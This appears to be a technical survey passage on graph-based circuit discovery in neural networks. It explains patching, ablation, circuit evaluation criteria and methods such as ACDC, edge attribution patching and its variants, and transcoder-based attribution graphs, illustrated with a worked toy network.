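# Graph-based methods for extracting small explanatory subcircuits from neural networks

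## Neural networks as graphs, and what makes a subgraph a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one thing the network does, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Research on circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal calculations. Researchers usually start by representing the network as a graph. Each node is a part of the network, and a directed edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output enters the second node's calculation. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges, and most of them make little difference to any single behaviour. To find the edges that matter, researchers measure how much each one affects the output, trace contributions from the output back towards the input, or use methods from graph theory that connect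 chosen nodes by short paths.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, made of many simple units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds the products. Most units then apply a nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero; units without this step are linear. A unit's activation is its value on a particular input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations vary with the input.

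Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They still lack a simpler description that is true of the network and that a person can follow.

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. An embedding step first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each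 layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back to it. After three layers, for instance, the residual stream is

h₃ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃

where h₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. (Real transformers also rescale the vector before each part. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a scaling factor that varies with the input.)

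Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position receives. The head then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", multiplies the average by a weight matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer.

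A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Logit differences appear throughout the literature because a single number shows whether the network gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one.

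### The computation graph

A computation graph is a directed graph whose nodes are parts of a network and whose edges carry one part's output to another's input. It has no cycles because in a single pass signals run only from earlier parts to later ones. Geiger and colleagues define an edge from Y to X as present if and only if changing Y changes X under at least one setting of all the other variables. An edge therefore means that Y can influence X, though on a particular input the influence may be large, tiny or zero.

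A network has no single correct computation graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the level of detail as the researcher's choice. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, individual neurons, or the separate query, key and value activations of a head, and each of these can have a copy for every token position.

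In the code that runs the model, the residual stream is a single running sum, and a head in layer 9, for example, takes that sum as its input. The sum contains the output of every earlier head and MLP layer as a separate term, so researchers usually split it up and draw an edge from each earlier component directly to the head. This makes the graph so dense that Conmy and colleagues work with about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. The edges also determine which effects count as "direct". If component B feeds both the output and component A, and A also feeds the output, then B has a direct effect through its own edge to the output and an indirect effect through A.

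### Where the idea of a circuit comes from

The current use of "circuit" comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* proposes that the basic elements of a network are features, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent a recognisable property such as a curve or a floppy ear. These directions are often single neurons. The essay defines a circuit as a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights that connect them.

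Their clearest case is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves at one angle. Positive weights connect it to earlier, cruder detectors for similar angles, and negative weights connect it to detectors for opposing angles. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues understood the detector well enough to set all its weights by hand and closely mimic the original. They also found that the wiring is hard to read when neurons have several unrelated meanings. For example, one neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its input window with car windows at the top, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. A connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can inspect separately.

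In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a language model and changed the definition of a circuit. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". The task is known as indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object. The nodes of their graph are components, mainly attention heads, and a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They note that this definition is coarser than that of Olah and colleagues. Their circuit also accounts for only one behaviour on one family of sentences, whereas the curve circuit describes how weights build one feature out of others, whatever the task.

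*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. The definition covers both traditions because the nodes may be components or features. The edges represent the flow of information between them. Here, a circuit means a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, which is a hypothesis that needs to be tested.

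### Patching and ablation

The tests compare a clean input, which produces the behaviour, with a corrupted input, which matches it as closely as possible but does not produce the behaviour. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues kept the template and put in three unrelated names, so the sentence stays grammatical but no name is the obvious answer.

Patching means replacing an activation with its value from another run and measuring how the output changes. In the most common form, a researcher runs the network on the corrupted input and stores all activations, then runs it on the clean input while overwriting one activation with its stored value. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. If M is the measure of interest, say the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the effect of the patched part is

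effect = M(clean run) − M(clean run with the patch).

To patch a single edge, the researcher changes the signal only where it enters one receiving node, while all other receivers still get the clean value. An edge score estimates how much such a patch changes the output, and programs can now compute this score for every edge in a network.

A patch is informative only if the two inputs and the patched part are well chosen. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), Gao and Gao gave language models a list of sentences labeled "foo" or "bar" according to their class, followed by a new sentence to label. Exchanging the two labels throughout the list reverses the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, copying the keys and values at the label tokens from the exchanged prompt, in every layer, reproduced the reversal exactly, lowering the log-probability of the originally correct label relative to the other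 by 7.18 nats (units of the natural logarithm). This doesn't reveal the mechanism, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens and any transformer would give the same result. A narrower patch was more useful. Copying only the values in layers 21 to 29 still produced 86% of the effect, so the upper layers must get the label's identity from those values.

Gao and Gao also controlled for the choice of input in these experiments. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept the original label, the relative log-probability fell by 2.87 nats. Substituting a different sentence of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08 nats. The answer evidently depended on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its wording.

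Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and used averages instead. Averaging removes whatever varies between sentences, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps whatever is constant. They averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names because one name always occurs twice in the original sentences, and an average over those would have kept that clue.

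Many researchers prefer to substitute values from a matched corrupted input, arguing that zeros and averages push the network into states that no real input produces. Conmy and colleagues share this preference, but on two tiny transformers whose algorithm was known in advance, their search did poorly with corrupted values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Which subgraph counts as a circuit therefore always depends on how the rest of the network is switched off.

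### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and later work still uses them. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full network M on the task, and F(C) is the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's output on the task. Wang and colleagues measured it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, M is the full network, and C is the circuit. The full network's average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Their circuit of 26 heads fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance. However, they ablated only attention heads. All the MLP layers kept running, and the model cannot do the task without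 the MLP layers after the first.

Other papers put faithfulness on a fixed scale. *MechRL* (2026) measures the gap between the circuit's predictions and the full network's, scoring a perfect match as 1 and an empty circuit as 0. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise gives the entire graph a score of 1, and it holds every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. Researchers still dispute which measure is best. Barez and colleagues would call this kind of test a test of sufficiency, and they pair it with a test of necessity, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and checks that the behaviour suffers. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

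Completeness is the requirement that the circuit contain everything in the network that contributes to the behaviour. A faithful circuit can fail it. Suppose a network has two identical, separate mechanisms C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to give the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet as an account of the network it leaves out half. To expose such gaps, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the full network and compare what remains. The circuit is complete if

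|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K inside C. With K = C₁ the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers correctly through C₂, so the difference is large.

A simpler circuit for the Mary-and-John task had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit, but this check quickly showed it to be incomplete, using only random choices of K. The 26-head circuit, the best known in a language model, passed the check with random choices of K and with whole groups of similar heads removed. It failed the hardest form of the check in its own paper, which picked K node by node to make the difference as large as possible. The worst case reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

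Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be needed. Removing one node at a time is not an adequate test, because if C contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a node from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ compensates, and the node looks unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore ask, for each node v, whether there is some set K of other nodes such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. With K = C₂, every node of C₁ passes. In the GPT-2 circuit, every node had some effect on this test, though for some heads it was as little as 1% of the original logit difference. A circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest possible one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, and only the strictest requires the circuit to be the smallest possible.

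### Weights, signals and measured influence

Drawings of circuits can look alike but show quite different things. Three graphs of the same network are especially easy to confuse.

| Graph | Nodes | What an edge stands for | Changes with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring of weights | neurons or features | a learned weight | no |
| Computation graph | components, neurons or features | a signal from one part to another, with no strength attached | no, apart from the number of token positions |
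| Measured influence on one prompt | the parts active on that prompt | how much one part contributed to another | yes |

The curve detector circuit described by Olah and colleagues is a subgraph of the network's neurons and weights. In their glossary, an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers and is labeled with the weight between them. In transformers, edges can also join layers that are further apart. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which connect the two layers directly through the residual stream.

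An edge with a large weight can have no influence on a given prompt, because nothing passes along it when the sending node's activation is zero. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build graphs of measured influence, where the strength of an edge is the sending feature's activation times the weight between the two features. Their features come from a substitute model that approximates the original model's MLP layers. They also tried to read the weights alone, without a prompt, and often found the result harder to interpret because of interference between weights. When they adjusted the weights for how strongly features are active together on real text, many connections with extremely small original weights ranked among the strong ones.

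The edges of the computation graph have no strengths until a researcher scores them. The scores turn it into a graph of influence, either for a single prompt or averaged over many. The GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues is based on averages over a family of sentences, whereas each graph of Ameisen and colleagues explains one output on one prompt. An edge missing from a single-prompt graph may still matter on another prompt.

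### The example network

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes it easier to compare methods. The example network has six nodes: an input x, four linear units a, b, c and d, and an output y. The clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0. There are eight edges, with these weights:

- x→a 1, a→y 2
- x→b 1, b→y −2
- x→c 1, c→d 1, d→y 3
- x→y 0.1

Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers of a simple transformer, so that its output becomes a sum with one term for each path from input to output. This method suits the example network well. In a purely linear network, each term is the input multiplied by all the weights along the path. On the clean input, the four paths of the example network contribute as follows, and together they give y = 3.1.

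| Path | Calculation | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|
| x→a→y | 1 × 1 × 2 | 2 |
| x→b→y | 1 × 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| x→c→d→y | 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 | 3 |
| x→y | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

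## Scoring edges by intervention and by gradient

The most direct way to score an edge is to patch it. The result is exact for that one patch, but every edge needs its own run of the network, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, gives approximate scores for all the edges at once. Most later methods are designed to recover the accuracy lost in this approximation.

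### ACDC: patching one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the direct approach in 2023 with an algorithm named ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Until then, researchers had started at the output, patched the connections leading into it by hand, and worked backwards from whichever ones mattered. ACDC does the same in a fixed order:

1. Take the full computation graph and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
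2. At each node, patch the incoming edges one by one. Edges deleted earlier stay at their corrupted values.
3. Measure how far the output now lies from the full network's output. If the patch has increased this distance by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The edges that remain at the end form the circuit. Conmy and colleagues recommend using the KL divergence as the distance. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if the two match. They found logit differences less stable, because a subgraph can favour the right answer more strongly than the full network does. In one run on the Mary-and-John task, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

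ACDC needs eight runs on the example network. The distance is the gap between y and its normal value of 3.1, and τ is 0.5. ACDC begins with the edges into y. Patching d→y lowers the output to 0.1, patching b→y raises it to 5.1, and patching a→y lowers it to 1.1, so all three edges stay. Patching x→y moves the output by only 0.1, so ACDC deletes that edge. The four edges further back all pass the threshold, which leaves a circuit of seven edges.

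The deletion slightly changes later tests, so an edge's result depends on which edges ACDC has already deleted. Patching x→b now raises the output to 5.0 and increases the distance by 1.8, whereas patching b→y, on the same path, increased it by 2 before the deletion. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which ACDC tested a node's incoming edges affected the outcome.

ACDC needs one forward pass per edge for every pair of inputs in the dataset. A search for the Mary-and-John circuit took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, with 50 sentences and each attention head treated as a single node. Searches with low thresholds, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours.

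ACDC succeeded most clearly on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small must continue a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept only 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and these covered all five component types in the known circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, it found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

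That circuit lacked the "negative" heads, which make the right answer less likely. ACDC recovered them only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold so far that 443 edges remained, and that subgraph also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not found. Testing edges one at a time can also miss components that matter only in combination.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues had found their circuit with path patching, which intervenes on a chosen route through the network. The researcher picks a sender and a receiver, replaces the sender's output with its corrupted value, and lets the change reach the output only through the receiver. In the first round, the logits are the receiver and every attention head is a sender. Heads with a large effect become the receivers in the next round, with earlier heads as senders, and the process repeats back towards the input.

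The number of runs grows quickly because each new receiver requires another sweep over the earlier heads. *APP* (accelerated path patching; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search by removing unpromising heads first. It borrows a low-compute pruning method that ranks heads by their weights and activations, and adds a second ranking based on how much a head's activations differ between clean and corrupted inputs. Path patching then searches only the heads that at least one ranking keeps. This cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computing time by 60% to 93%.

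The two methods do not always find the same circuit, however. For GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, ordinary path patching found 21 heads that preserved 97% of the logit difference. The accelerated version found 19 heads, including 18 of those 21, but its circuit preserved only 82%. In GPT-2 large, the accelerated version recovered only about a third of the heads in the circuit for gendered pronouns. Andersen and colleagues left MLP layers out of both searches, so neither search can explain a behaviour that depends on particular MLP layers.

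### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with a gradient. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), treats the output measure M as a function of the signal e on one edge and approximates that function by a straight line at the clean input:

M(e′) ≈ M(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂M/∂e

Here e is the clean signal, e′ is the corrupted one, and ∂M/∂e is the gradient. For vectors, the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Rearranging gives the effect of the patch:

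M(e) − M(e′) ≈ (e − e′) · ∂M/∂e

This would still require a separate gradient for every edge, but a node's input is the sum of the signals on its incoming edges. A small change to any one signal therefore changes the sum by the same amount, and the gradient with respect to the edge equals the gradient with respect to the receiving node's input. For an edge from u to v,

score(u→v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (gradient of M at the input of v).

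Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes the gradient at every node in a single backward pass. EAP therefore needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, however many edges there are. Syed and colleagues describe the compute ACDC needs as exponential in the number of nodes. This overstates the contrast, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes.

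In the example network, the signal on an edge is the sender's output times the edge's weight. All corrupted signals are zero, so the differences equal the clean signals.

| Edge | Difference in signal | Gradient at receiving node | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x→a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a→y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x→b | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| b→y | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| x→c | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| c→d | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| d→y | 3 | 1 | 3 |
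| x→y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

These scores are exact because EAP uses a linear approximation and the output here is a linear function of every signal. Patching x→a, for example, does lower y from 3.1 to 1.1. The edges on one path all get the same score because each carries the path's whole contribution. The scores of the four edges into y add up to 3.1, as do the scores of the four edges out of x, but adding all eight would count the longer paths more than once.

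EAP's linear approximation can be poor because transformers are not linear. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with true patching effects in a four-layer transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The scores were about twice as large as the true effects and accounted for only 27% of their variance. The worst errors they examined came from edges that start at the embeddings.

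Even so, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect standards. They advise running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the Python task.

### When the gradient is zero

A nonlinear unit can have a large effect and a gradient of zero. Consider a unit that computes f(z) = min(z, 1), which rises with z up to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the clean value is z = 2 and the corrupted value is z = 0. Patching changes the output from f(2) = 1 to f(0) = 0, so the true change is 1. But the gradient at z = 2 is 0, so the EAP score is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0, which makes the edge look irrelevant.

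Taking the gradient at the corrupted value, z = 0, also gives the wrong score. The gradient there is 1, so the score is 2, twice the true change. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 2 corrects this. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The average gradient times the distance travelled always equals the total change, provided the path changes only this one signal.

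The KL divergence has the same problem. It measures how far an output is from the network's own clean output, so at the clean input it is at its minimum of zero and every gradient vanishes. EAP therefore cannot use it, even though researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL divergence, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

### Averaging gradients along a path: EAP-IG and EAP-GP

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, brought this averaging to circuits. It comes from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, runs the network on each blend, and averages the gradients at the receiving node:

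score(u→v) = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · average over k = 1, …, m of the gradient at v, with input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

where z and z′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings and m is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues use five. For the unit min(z, 1), five steps put the gradient at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average is 0.4 and the score 0.8, which is close to the true change of 1.

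In a real network, the score only approximates the effect of patching an edge, even with many steps, because blending the inputs changes every activation together, whereas a patch changes one edge. Interpolating each node's output separately comes closer to a real patch, but it takes more compute as the network gets deeper, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed similarly to blending the inputs.

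They tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gains varied widely:

- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which is essential to the task.
- For naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 on a scale where 1 means full performance. On the greater-than task it led by about 0.1 for small circuits.
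- On the Mary-and-John task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by true patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects than EAP's did, above 0.8 on every task, and its ranking agreed more often with the true ranking on the 50 or so most important edges. However, it did not consistently estimate the effects with less error. A circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on the most important edges, which may explain why EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits without being more accurate overall.

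Most of the steps on a straight path can still fall where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge in the Mary-and-John task and found the gradient nearly flat over the first and last fifths of the path, which they call saturation regions. Their method, EAP-GP, builds the path one step at a time, each time moving in the direction that most quickly brings the network's output closer to its output for the corrupted activation. It then averages the gradients at the points along the path, as EAP-IG does.

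They compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, with circuits that kept 2.5% of the edges. A faithfulness of 100% means full performance.

| Method | Mary-and-John: faithfulness | Time | Greater-than: faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The paper's headline improvement of 17.7% is the difference, in percentage points, between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on the first task. Most gains were smaller, including one of about two points on a gender-bias task. EAP-GP also takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, and using more than five steps sometimes made its circuits worse.

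EAP-GP also does not completely solve the saturation problem, because it needs a nonzero gradient, even if a small one. At z = 2 the unit min(z, 1) is flat, so no small change in z brings the output closer to its corrupted value, and EAP-GP cannot take its first step.

### Estimating the error itself

Another approach is to keep the single gradient and calculate how far off it is likely to be. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this for whole components, mainly attention heads, rather than for edges. If δ is the change in a component's activation, then

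change in M ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The first term is the usual score and the second corrects for curvature. The correction costs one additional backward pass, because H never has to be computed in full.

The curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with that of the whole path from the neuron to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the neuron's own curvature made the scores far worse. A gradient score can therefore be wrong even for a component that behaves almost linearly.

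The errors below are for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, the correction lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and dividing the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. The five steps reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5%. Computing integrated gradients separately for each head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of that size. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps brought it down to 18%.

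A high ratio of the correction to the original score can also warn that the original score is inaccurate. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by its gradient score. Its ratio was 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang treat as suspicious, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged by this ratio gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. However, the ratio can't detect the error for min(z, 1), because both the slope and the curvature are zero at the clean value.

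### Scores at different token positions

ACDC and EAP usually treat a head as one node for the whole text, although the head computes a separate output at every token position. An edge's score is then a sum over positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this sum can hide a mechanism. Scores with opposite signs can cancel. If a and b in the example network were the same head at two positions, its scores of 2 and −2 would sum to zero, and the head would appear to have no effect. An edge with one large effect at a single position can also rank below an edge with small effects at many positions.

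To see how often this happens, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task with and without cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, whereas rankings from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%. The second problem had an effect of about the same size. Conmy and colleagues had already found a case of it in the circuit that completes Python documentation, where one attention head has two functions at different positions and ACDC could not separate them.

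Haklay and colleagues' method, PEAP, gives every component a separate node at each position. Attention heads carry information between positions, so the graph also needs edges that cross positions. The plain EAP formula does not cover these edges because a head combines its keys, queries and values nonlinearly. PEAP replaces one key, query or value vector with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient with respect to it. It still uses a linear approximation, but only for the part of the network after the head.

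On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. An ordinary circuit that includes an edge must include it at every position.

The sentences in that dataset all have the same length and structure. For more varied text, Haklay and colleagues divide each example into labeled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span and average them over examples. Language models can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. Not all later work scores positions separately, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still sums its scores over positions.

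### Learned scores and the current leader

The best results now come from learning the scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, describe a method, MAttr, that starts with a score of zero for every edge or component and improves the scores by gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of parts that may stay clean.
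2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the network with each part's output blended between its clean computation and its corrupted value, according to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the network favours the right answer more strongly.

The same scores must work for every budget, so they produce a single ranking in which the best 10 parts are always among the best 20. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient in training is equivalent to a centred version of the older EAP-style score, calculated on the blended network. They also prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores match a form of integrated gradients on average. Further training can correct those scores by testing them with many parts ablated together. The learned rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods for MLP layers, but not for attention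 heads.

MAttr's edge version ranks first on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on 12 combinations of model and task, with models up to Llama-3.1-8B. It scores 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Circuits that matched the full network at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means MAttr's circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full network does.

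Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and gives most weight to large circuits. They therefore add a measure of how often small circuits still prefer the right answer. On this measure, MAttr either beats integrated gradients or comes close, depending on node type. The benchmark's second measure counts any departure from the full network's performance as an error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this second measure to evaluate RelP, which modifies the rules of backpropagation, and finds that RelP works well for edges between large components.

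MAttr is therefore the leading method for finding parts that produce the right answer when everything else is corrupted. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a rival method, notes that MAttr's published circuits were optimized for exactly what the benchmark's faithfulness metric measures. The circuits may therefore omit parts that contribute to the behaviour in the full network, such as the negative heads that ACDC missed.

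## Attribution graphs built from learned features

Whole attention heads and MLP layers are coarse nodes. Each has many unrelated roles in different texts, so a circuit that includes the ninth MLP layer, for example, shows where a step happens but reveals very little about what the step is. Neurons are much smaller, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers have therefore trained additional models that rewrite a network's activations in terms of features, and use those features as nodes.

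In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this idea to build a full procedure called circuit tracing. For a given prompt, it produces an attribution graph, which records how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

### Transcoders

The simplest model for finding features is a sparse autoencoder. It converts a vector of activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

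z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The encoder matrix W_enc determines which direction in h activates each feature, and the decoder matrix W_dec determines which direction the feature adds to the output. The function f sets negative values to zero. The list z is often at least 32 times as long as h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low.

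A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. This makes edges easier to calculate. With autoencoders on both sides of an MLP layer, the influence of one feature on another passes through the layer's nonlinear step, which a gradient can only approximate. A transcoder replaces the layer, so the path between features no longer includes that step.

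Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a model takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l and ŷˡ is the reconstructed MLP output, then

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = sum over k = 1, …, l of W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error over all layers, plus a penalty of λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i) for each feature i. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore mainly limits how many features are active.

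Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of the time. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and its reconstruction error was 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Training takes substantial compute. They estimate 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and more than 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

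Cross-layer features shorten paths through the graph because networks often repeat the same information at many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders replaced all of these with features in layer 1. In a graph for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output was 3.7 edges long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

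However, the shorter cross-layer graph can be wrong about the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original network, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the network's computation.

### A replacement model for one prompt

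Substituting the transcoders for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and its most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. Small errors in early layers grow in later ones, so this version is too inaccurate to explain any particular output.

For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, which differs in two ways:

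- At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This error term is a constant vector.
- They freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights each head gives to earlier tokens, at their values from the original run. They do the same with the denominators that rescale the residual stream.

The local replacement model then matches every activation and logit of the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match also holds by construction, however poor the transcoder, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which agrees with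 the curve at that point but may diverge from it as soon as one moves away.

### How the edges get their weights

The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at three token positions appears as three nodes. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

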